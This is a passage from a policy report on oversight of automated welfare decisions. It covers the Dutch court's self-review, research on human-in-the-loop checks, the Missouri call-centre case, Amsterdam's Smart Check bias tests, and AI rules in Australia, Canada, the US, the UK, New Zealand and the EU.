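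After parliament criticised the courts, the judges reviewed their own conduct. Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases", 2021) draws on interviews with parents, lawyers, tax officials and judges, and on an analysis of rulings since 2008. An external committee supervised the work. The judges still thought full repayment appropriate when parents could prove none of their costs, but concluded that it was wrong for parents who had proved part of them. They also concluded that the court could and should have changed course earlier and had failed to give these parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect, and the court apologised.

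The judges valued a single strict reading of the law because it treated everyone alike and made outcomes predictable, but it left them no room for a proportionate result when someone had made a small mistake. From about 2015, the court began to examine government decisions more closely in other fields, such as gas extraction and the closure of homes, but not in the childcare cases. It now intends to question whether an agency's information is complete, look for facts itself when a citizen faces a much stronger opponent, and encourage disagreement among its judges.

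The court investigated its own conduct and still found against itself on the main point. The review did not reopen closed cases, however, so parents who wanted an old ruling revised had to ask the court to do it.

### Officials who check the software

Governments often answer such criticism by promising that a person will check the software's results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) sorted 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on human oversight of government algorithms by the safeguard each relies on. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the software's advice. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, without defining it precisely. Ten of the 41 concern controversial American risk scores in criminal justice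 and child protection, so these counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide.

Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies ask. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an official approve each one with a click. Officials with real discretion often defer to the software (automation bias) or overrule it in the wrong cases. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, typically to detain people whom the score favoured releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In some experiments, people trusted wrong recommendations more when they came with an explanation. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

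He also finds that these policies make flawed software look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of child neglect by the likelihood that the child will be removed from home, and one evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green also accepts that better design might help, for example by making officials reach a provisional decision before they see the software's. DWP applies a similar idea when it hides the risk score from the staff who decide on Universal Credit advances.

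Much of Green's evidence also comes from predictions that the person checking cannot verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. Benefits officials can often check the facts, because a payslip shows what someone earned and an assessor can see that a client cannot get out of bed. Green's findings are therefore a weak argument for Australia's ban on overriding the aged-care tool, and he does not want to leave decisions to software alone. They are a much better argument against approving a doubtful tool on the grounds that staff will correct it.

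In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) say that staff who oversee automated systems in benefits agencies need the power to change, suspend or end a system, enough time to analyse its decisions, suitable training, and tools that show them the relevant facts when they need them. They wrote for two American advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, after a workshop with officials, experts and benefit recipients. They also want recipients to have a say in whether an agency adopts a system at all. They admit that research has not yet established which forms of oversight work in benefits, or what the training should contain. They are too optimistic when they cite Green's article to support the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, which is close to the opposite of his conclusion.

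Time is the hardest of these to provide, since agencies automate largely to make more decisions with fewer people. If staff at Services Australia spent five minutes checking each of the 468.5 million claims it processed in 2023-24, the checks would take about 39 million hours, or about 24,400 people working 1,600 hours a year. An agency that wants thorough checks would have to limit them to a sample, or to the decisions that take money away.

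### Missouri: when there is no wrong decision to find

A systemic error can occur outside a formula or risk score, for example in how a state handles phone calls. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which the states run, helps about 42 million Americans buy food. Missouri applicants must complete an interview within 30 days, usually by calling the state. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, applicants told a federal court that they could not get through, including one who had called ten times in three days. Nearly half of all refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview, rather than a finding of ineligibility. The judge ruled that the state had violated due process and ordered it to improve.

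In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) discuss a ruling that they believe was the first to find that a call centre violated due process. The harm came from having too few staff for the number of calls, though no single instruction in the system was unlawful. An applicant who won an appeal might have to phone the same line again.

Erlang-A, the usual formula for staffing a call centre, assumes that people who hang up never call back, so it treats them as a reduction in demand. That may be reasonable for a shop, but people who need food try again. Suppose 1,000 new applicants call each day, staff can answer 800 calls, and everyone who fails calls again the next day. On the first day, 80 per cent get through. By the tenth, 1,800 people from earlier days are also calling, so 800 out of 2,800, or 29 per cent, get through.

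Daw and colleagues modelled how people move between four groups: people on the phone or waiting, people who will call back within hours, people who will call back after some days, and people who receive SNAP and must renew it every six months. They fitted the model to daily reports from four call centres between September 2021 and December 2023, made public through the lawsuit. One centre received about 2,900 calls a day, but only about 620 of them came from new applicants, by the model's estimate. According to the model, that centre would need 194 staff instead of 52 to bring the average wait below a minute, while Erlang-A gives 125. At another centre, where waits were already short, both methods give 58.

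The state had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff. According to the model, the busy centre could cut waits to under two minutes with no new staff if calls took 75 per cent less time, or with 50 more staff if calls took half as long. These numbers are rough, partly because the records do not show who called back, so the researchers had to assume a range of behaviour. The observed wait for callers who reached an agent at that centre was 118 minutes, and the model's estimates were off by 27 minutes on average. The model is more useful for comparing options than for setting a budget.

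Daw and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied American disability insurance and argued that appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. Mashaw thought agencies should continuously measure the accuracy, fairness and speed of the whole system. In Missouri, that would have meant publishing how many calls failed and how many refusals followed a missed interview, figures that came out in court.

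### An explanation is not evidence

People who reach a hearing still have to show that the software is wrong. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that an explanation alone is not enough, since someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 cannot check it. Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries and in fields including benefits, employment and credit. For each, he recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about how the system worked, such as its inputs, outputs or logic. He counted a challenge as successful if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a favourable judgment, a court order or a regulator's finding against the defendant.

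| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still running | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The six challenges that failed despite full access were all against online platforms, which an American law shields from liability for what their users post. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with evidence won more than 90 per cent of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none, and they lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no evidence. Evidence also mattered in the challenge to Idaho's disability budgets, where the plaintiffs' experts could find the flaws only after the court made the state disclose its spreadsheet.

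The gap between a 93 per cent success rate with any access and 9 per cent with none overstates the effect of access. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in a strong case, so Stewart does not claim that access causes success. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims were general. Specific claims are also more likely to win, so part of the link between access and success comes from how he defined access. Only 11 cases without access had finished, and Stewart coded everything alone. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he gave the same answer on access in 47.

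Stewart proposes a right to test the software that made the decision. Within 30 days, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case and see how the result changed, without seeing the code. With the invented care tool described earlier, the woman could change her answer about meals and discover that her original answer had reduced her care by ten hours a week. She would not learn from these tests that the tool ignores seizures unless she noticed that it had no question about them. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests, to keep people from using the results to learn how to avoid detection.

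### What an appeal needs

Even a tiny rate of successful appeals could repair a faulty system if each success obliged the agency to correct all similar cases. Suppose 10,000 people have received a wrong decision and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appealing and winning, about the rate at which tribunal members questioned averaging. The chance that nobody wins is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. A duty to correct similar cases would therefore almost certainly get all 10,000 people their money, instead of about ten. This assumes that the appeals are independent and that reviewers can recognise the mistake, which the Dutch court did not do for eight years.

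People can win an appeal only if they hear about the decision in time. Michigan sent its questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked, so agencies should also notify people by post or phone before a decision takes effect. The reasons they give should include the rule, the data and the arithmetic, so that a relative or an adviser can redo the calculation.

Payment should continue until the appeal is over, as *Goldberg* required for welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that Services Australia not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. The agency will lose some money to people who turn out to be ineligible. New applicants have no payment to continue, so they need a fast decision instead.

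The reviewer must be able to examine the facts and replace the decision. *The Guardian* reported that, for Australia's new disability budgets, the tribunal can only send the case back. That returns the person to the formula they were appealing against.

Some faults make similar cases harder to find than others. Australia could identify the people with averaged debts because its records showed how officials had calculated each debt. But if a care tool never asked about seizures, the agency would have no list of people who have them and would have to write to everyone or reassess a sample. The agency would also have a financial reason to define "similar" narrowly, so somebody outside it would need to check the search.

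## How far do ethics principles and self-assessment get?

People can appeal only after a decision has gone wrong, so governments also ask agencies to check their own software for faults beforehand. Some publish principles or guidance that agencies are free to ignore. Some issue directives that bind their departments, though no outsider checks whether they comply. Others keep registers in which agencies describe the systems they run. These measures need no Act of Parliament, and claimants can rarely enforce them in court.

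### Advice that Australia already had

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a guide to automated decisions in February 2007, eight years before Robodebt began. It advised agencies to make sure that the rules in their software matched the law, to test the software with people who knew the policy, and to keep a record of how it reached each result. Following the first piece of advice would have required officials to ask whether the law allowed income averaging. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services considered that question in 2014 and correctly concluded that it did not. Robodebt went ahead because officials could disregard the guide, just as they disregarded the lawyers' advice.

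The Australian government published its AI Ethics Principles in 2019, the year it stopped raising debts based on averaged income. The principles include fairness, transparency and a way to contest decisions, but they are voluntary and cover only AI. The government has also not implemented its planned Digital Protections Framework.

### An AI policy that misses most of the software

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has since gone beyond principles. Its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), whose second version took effect on 15 December 2025, requires departments to adopt a strategy for AI, make named people accountable for each use and assess the riskier uses. ACS (2025), the professional body for Australian IT workers, explains that a use is within scope if, for example, it influences administrative decisions or its failure could cause more than insignificant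 harm. Robodebt would have met both tests if it had been AI.

DAFF, the agriculture department, excludes rules-based automation from its published account of its AI use, on the grounds that such systems do not infer how to produce their results. Almost all of Services Australia's automations are rules-based. Even for AI, some departments are still preparing. DSS, the social services department that was responsible for Robodebt's policy, lists its framework for assessing AI uses as "in development" in an entry dated 1 December 2026.

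The first version of the policy required agencies to appoint an accountable official and to publish a statement about their use of AI by February 2025, but it set no penalty for failing to do so. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) searched for the statements six months after the deadline and found no public list of them or of the agencies required to publish one. The DTA then shared its own list of 92 bodies, all of which it appeared to consider compliant, although one had ceased operations in 2014. The researchers could not find statements from 30 other bodies that the policy might cover, including the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs Australia's disability scheme.

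Of the 110 statements they found, 14 did not mention human oversight, and half of those came from agencies that were using AI. Another 19 repeated or paraphrased the wording of the government's standard for such statements. The Treasury, for example, wrote that, without human intervention, the public neither deals with its AI directly nor is "significantly impacted" by it. This could mean that the public never encounters the Treasury's AI, that the effects are small, or that they are large but an official steps in. Weatherall and colleagues call this "literal compliance" and blame it on the standard, which does not distinguish between the three possibilities. Other agencies disclosed more than they had to. IP Australia, which registers trade marks, reported a fully automated tool for checking them.

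### What 23 agencies told the public

Australia's information commissioner looked at automation of every kind, whether or not it was AI. In October 2025 staff at OAIC searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, under 64 different statutes. They wanted to know whether an ordinary person could find out, with fairly simple searches, if an agency was using that authority. The commissioner published the results in January 2026:

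| What the agency published | Agencies |
|---|---|
| It automates some decisions | 4 |
| A reference to automation, without confirming that it uses any | 9 |
| Nothing about automated decisions | 10 |
| A policy or guidelines on automated decisions | 0 |

Some of the silent agencies may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency with the authority to automate decisions may not use it. The reviewers searched for outside evidence rather than asking the agencies, and concluded that two more were probably automating decisions, although the report's appendix marks three.

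One of these agencies, a regulator, had promised in a published AI statement that it does not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. It also uses software to calculate fees in its online portal, which the reviewers discovered only from an official document explaining the regulations. The AI statement could still have been true, because a fee calculator is not AI.

The four agencies that disclosed their automation were the tax office, Services Australia, the veterans' department and the health department. The health department is also responsible for the aged-care assessment tool whose secrecy the Ombudsman criticised a year later. An agency could therefore be among the most open in the review without explaining how its software reached a result.

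The Freedom of Information Act already required these agencies to publish the rules and practices they use in making decisions. But the commissioner's guidelines did not mention automation, and the office planned to consult on changing them in 2026. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, a new duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies starts on 10 December 2026 and also applies to ordinary software.

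### Canada: a questionnaire that sets the safeguards

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, is much more specific. It binds federal departments and covers any system that replaces or assists an official's judgement in an administrative decision, including rules-based systems. Before such a system goes live, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards. The answers earn points, and the score determines what else the department has to do:

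| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects on people | Who may decide | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | Brief and reversible | Software alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and reversible | Software alone | At least one expert |
| III | 51–75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert |
| IV | over 75% | Permanent | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts |

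The department must publish the assessment, along with the peer review or a plain summary of it. The reviewers come from outside the department, but the department chooses them. They may be academics, charities, officials of another government or a paid contractor.

The department also answers the questionnaire itself. If it reports enough safeguards, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the score. This moves a system that scored 58 per cent from level III to level II, where decisions may be fully automated. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level can then change only if the department completes a new assessment. Departments must review and update their published assessments on a schedule.

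The directive excludes systems that departments built or bought before April 2020, including much of the software that pays benefits. It also does not bind the provinces, so it would not have covered Ontario's faulty welfare system.

Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that issued the directive. More have followed, but World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. It also reported that quality improved once lawyers and subject specialists joined the IT staff who had written the early ones. The published assessments do not show how many other systems should have had one.

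### The United States: one memorandum replaces another

The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. It gave agencies until December of that year to meet minimum standards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using that AI. The memorandum presumed that software for deciding who gets benefits or for detecting benefit fraud fell into this category. Agencies had to assess each system's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, look for discrimination and offer people a human review.

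A new administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21. The new memorandum kept the impact assessments, testing, monitoring, human oversight and appeals for what it calls high-impact AI, but dropped the specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. After that, an agency must stop using a system that falls short unless the agency's own chief AI officer grants a waiver.

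Neither memorandum covers software that only follows rules written by people, and neither binds state governments, which ran the fraud system in Michigan and the care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho.

### Britain's register

Since November 2021, British public bodies have been able to publish descriptions of their software online using a standard template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024. The rule covers algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal directly with the public, so it is broader than Australia's AI policy.

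Few bodies followed the standard while it was voluntary. In an autumn 2023 National Audit Office survey cited by Computer Weekly, only 8 of 32 public bodies said they always or usually complied. The mandate changed little at first. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that 53 of the 59 records on the register in May 2025 were less than a year old, so the register held about six in the months after the mandate. In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) criticised the low number of departments reporting.

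The government then promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record for every relevant tool departments had identified by March of that year. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that it did so, and the register held 125 records when *Designing transparency for government AI* came out in early 2026. A deadline and criticism from MPs seem to have achieved more than the mandate alone.

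The promise covered only the tools that departments had identified themselves, and left out the public bodies attached to them. Ian Murray, the responsible minister, confirmed in a written answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), that no single reporting system counts every AI tool in use. He also explained that the government enforces the standard by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before they get money for a new tool. This is a real sanction, but it doesn't affect tools that are already running and need no new money.

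#### The welfare department's records

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published its first record on 10 February 2025, a year after the mandate. It covered a tool used in deciding disability benefit claims. In January, a member of the public had asked for a list of the tools DWP planned to add. DWP refused, saying it wanted to choose when to publish, though it had set no date. In September, ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) rejected this argument and ordered DWP to release the list within 30 days or risk proceedings for contempt of court. The order relied on freedom of information law because the ATRS gives people outside government no rights.

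The record for the Universal Credit advances model appeared that December. DWP withheld 17 of its entries under an exemption meant to protect law enforcement, including those on how often the department uses the model, how the model is built, and how the department collected and cleaned the training data. The published part describes the model's purpose and general type, the human review and some claims about performance. It doesn't name any facts about claimants that the model uses. Some secrecy is reasonable, since people could use the details to evade detection, but Amsterdam published far more about a similar model.

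### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application looks odd enough to pass to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and in some cases visit their home unannounced. By the city's own figures, investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, be right more often and save €2.4 million a year. After the childcare benefits affair, it also wanted to prove that such a model could be fair. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through the people involved, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the statistics.

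#### The precautions

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which scores each fact about an applicant separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see what produced a result. Smart Check used 15 facts, such as a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who checked whether it needed a full investigation. A different official made the final decision.

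The city also carried out a human rights assessment and trained staff not to trust the model too much. Its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

After several meetings, the Participation Council, which represented people on benefits, advised the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so putting every applicant through a model was disproportionate. The city used the council's comments to cut the number of variables and remove age, but continued the experiment.

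#### The bias tests

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and specialists checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first model treated Dutch citizens and other applicants very differently:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
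| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. That share was about 30 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants. However, the same model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants.

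No adjustment could have made the two groups equal on all four rows of the table. The table implies that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had something worth investigating, against 47 per cent of the Dutch. If the city had reduced the share of all applicants wrongly flagged to 15 per cent in both groups, the model would still have flagged 37 per cent of non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong (15 out of 40) and 28 per cent of Dutch ones (15 out of 53). Part of the difference between 60 and 47 may have come from the officials who labelled the cases, since the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. Choosing among these measures is a political decision, but the city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

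The tests also covered the caseworkers, a comparison governments rarely make. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications with real problems, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse for applications without problems. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants widened, which the city had not looked for.

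#### The pilot and the decision to stop

From spring to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was meant to flag fewer people, but it flagged more than before and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged.

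More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The cutoff was therefore probably too low, which would explain the excess of flags. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the cutoff, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The reversal could partly be chance. If the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 13 between groups of that size, so a gap of 18 is weak evidence of a real difference. A pilot three times as long could have settled the question, and the project's staff asked for another 12 months.

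The city gives a more favourable account in its summary on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The small numbers support calling the bias analysis inconclusive, but the performance claim is harder to accept because it conflicts with the outcome data the city gave the journalists. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no current results to compare it with.

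In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because he could not rule out discrimination, and the council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The national Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the city's pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and is better at picking cases. Anyone who relied on the register would think Amsterdam had dropped a successful model.

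#### Did self-testing work?

On a favourable reading, this is how self-assessment should work. The city tested before deploying and stopped when the results were bad. The experiment cost about as much as the minimum compensation for 18 parents in the childcare benefits affair. The city also gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on data that privacy law did not allow it to share.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, told it that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as migrant women, and that officials would struggle to detect bias against such combinations of traits. He thought no adjustment would make it right to use the model on welfare applicants. The pilot supports the narrower part of his argument, since a careful team with a good budget corrected one bias and could not show that the result was fair. It doesn't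 show that a fair model is impossible. Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

Amsterdam's self-testing worked largely because Groot Wassink had to answer to a council and a public that remembered the childcare affair. He said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's family benefits fund confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. DWP tested its model, found larger disparities than Amsterdam's and kept it running. Amsterdam's 22 per cent gap would have passed DWP's standard, which treats ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 as unremarkable.

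### The case for soft rules

Governments can write and correct soft rules more quickly than legislation. Australia replaced the first version of its AI policy after 15 months, and Canada plans to review its directive every two years. A rule that covers every system from a chatbot to a pension formula will contain mistakes, and an official can fix a template faster than a parliament can amend an Act. Staff who help to write an assessment may also learn something and care about the result, as the better Canadian assessments and the Amsterdam team suggest. Berkers, a data scientist on Smart Check, was drawn to the project because it was trying something new. People who fear punishment are also less likely to look for problems.

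The evidence supports using ethics principles and self-assessment in agencies that want to know whether their software is fair, but it gives little reason to think that such soft rules can restrain an agency with a motive to avoid finding out. Robodebt's officials had accurate advice but also a savings target, and another questionnaire would have gone to the same people. Soft rules also do little to make agencies honest about which systems they leave out, because an agency usually decides for itself whether a system is within scope.

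Flexibility also makes safeguards easy to remove. The US government dropped its discrimination checks about a year after introducing them, without a vote in Congress. Johnson (2026) reported that the Australian government had scrapped an advisory body it had promised would help agencies with AI. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which had told the city to stop Smart Check 20 months before the city did so, ceased to exist in 2024.

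## What do binding laws already require?

Legal provisions on automated decisions either give a computer's result the legal force of an official's decision or restrain agencies by requiring tests, human review or disclosure. Provisions of the first kind mainly protect the agency from legal challenge, so a country can have plenty of law on automation and still give claimants very little protection.

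### Making a computer's decision count

Statutes usually give a minister or senior official the power to grant or refuse a benefit, and a court may doubt that a computer can exercise it. In *Pintaric v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt. The tax office said the letter was a mistake. The Federal Court held, by two judges to one, that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

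Agencies that pay millions of people need to remove any doubt about whether software can legally make their decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian officials who are preparing legislation, says software needs express legal authority to make a decision under an Act. The usual clause names a person, such as a departmental Secretary, and treats the software's decisions as that person's own. The clause in the *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII) also lets that person replace the software's decision. Britain has had a similar rule since 1998. *Use of computers*, a section of the Social Security Act, allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

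These clauses help claimants by assigning the decision to somebody whom the law holds answerable, so the ordinary routes of review and appeal stay open. But they do not ensure that the software applies the law correctly. Australian social security law already contained such a clause when Robodebt began.

Under the guidance note, officials should think more carefully about decisions that need judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts. Senate committees will check whether the software could apply fixed criteria to cases that need individual consideration. The note also calls for safeguards, but it leaves the Attorney-General's Department to specify them and is not official policy.

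#### New Zealand's general power

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays the country's benefits, was already automating decisions in 33 processes, according to papers in its *Official Information Act request* (2025). It had clear authority in legislation for only one of them, the treatment of some child support payments. The ministry argued for a general power to automate decisions in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025). It estimated that without automation it would need about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks each year just to grant a winter heating payment to more than 900,000 people.

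New Zealand's Parliament passed the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* under urgency in May 2026 (1News, *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*, 2026), and it became law on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, 2026). The bill lets the ministry approve software to make any decision or exercise any power under the laws it administers, and under assistance programmes that have no basis in legislation (New Zealand Legislation, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*). It also repealed a list that had limited automation to particular matters.

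In return, the ministry must have a standard for automated decisions that covers seven topics, including accuracy, bias and human oversight. It must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission on the standard, but the ministry itself approves it. Under earlier safeguards that still apply, a person must always be available to decide instead of the software, and staff can replace an automated decision with one that is better for the claimant. The standard also bars the ministry from automating reviews of automated decisions. Applicants for Australian aged care would be better off under these rules than under their current ones.

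The law does not require anyone outside the ministry to check whether it follows the standard. According to its papers, the ministry considered external reviews but rejected them because of the cost and the shortage of skilled reviewers. It thought they would suit a government-wide oversight body, which New Zealand does not have. The Privacy Commissioner's office agreed on that point but remained concerned about the general power, according to the Ministry of Social Development's (2026) disclosure statement on the bill. The bill created no penalties or new appeal rights, according to the same statement.

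The ministry began using the law on the day it took effect. A New Zealand Gazette (2026) notice dated 1 July describes software that reviews two benefits for people raising other people's children. The software continues the payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer does not reply in time. Like Michigan's fraud system, it acts against people who do not reply. A suspension is much milder than a fraud finding, and the ministry must normally give 20 working days' notice. But it cancels the benefit after eight weeks without a reply, and a carer who never saw the notice still loses the money.

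Courts can also strike down a provision that authorises automated decisions. South Africa's High Court struck down the regulations that let software refuse a grant, and Arkansas lost its care formula in court because the state had not properly told the public about the change.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts the strictest conditions on "high-risk" uses. These include benefits decisions because claimants typically depend on the payments and are in a vulnerable position, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so the category would cover a system that raises debts.

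The system must still count as AI. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a European version of Robodebt or of Australia's aged-care algorithm. Amsterdam's Smart Check would count as AI because it learned from past investigations.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies software that decides whether to grant a benefit as high-risk. It excludes tools that merely recommend which office should handle an application or use anonymised data to suggest suitable services. A fraud score should not be excluded, even if an agency argues that it also just decides who handles a claim, because the score evaluates the applicant and the Act allows no exceptions for listed systems that profile people. However, the provider, meaning the company or agency that develops the system, makes this classification itself. It has to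 document its reasons, but a regulator may never ask for them.

#### Who has to do what

Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider must identify its risks, check the quality of its training data, test its accuracy and write technical documentation. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights.

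The public body that uses the system is a "deployer". It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff with the authority to act, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.

A public body must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The Act does not require the body to consult claimants.

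| Duty | Who carries it out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system and declare that it complies | Provider | The provider itself; a regulator may check later |
| Enter the system in an EU database | Provider | Regulator; the public can read the entry |
| Enter its use of the system in the database, with a summary of the rights assessment | Public body | Regulator; the public can read the entry |
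| Oversee the system and keep logs | Public body | Regulator |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights | Public body | The public body itself, which sends the results to the regulator |
| Explain the system's role in a decision | Public body, if the person asks | Regulator or court, if the person complains |

The weakest requirement is in the top row of the table. The Act requires an outside body to certify a system before launch mainly for some biometric systems and for products like medical devices, not for benefits systems. A welfare agency that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so it tests the model, declares it compliant and assesses its effects on claimants itself. Amsterdam was in roughly this position, and few agencies have tested their own systems as carefully as it did.

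People have a right to an explanation if they consider that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The public body must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Claimants do not get the code or a chance to test the software, although that kind of evidence was associated with success in the legal challenges Stewart collected.

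National regulators, called market surveillance authorities, enforce the Act. They can demand documentation and training data, and source code when other checks have not been enough. They can also order a provider to fix a system or take it out of use. These powers provide enforceable third-party oversight, but no regulator has to inspect any particular benefits system. A regulator that waits for complaints will miss errors that claimants do not notice.

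Breaches of the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined. This maximum does not apply to breaches of the rights assessment requirement or the duty to explain, so penalties for those depend on national law.

#### Postponed to December 2027

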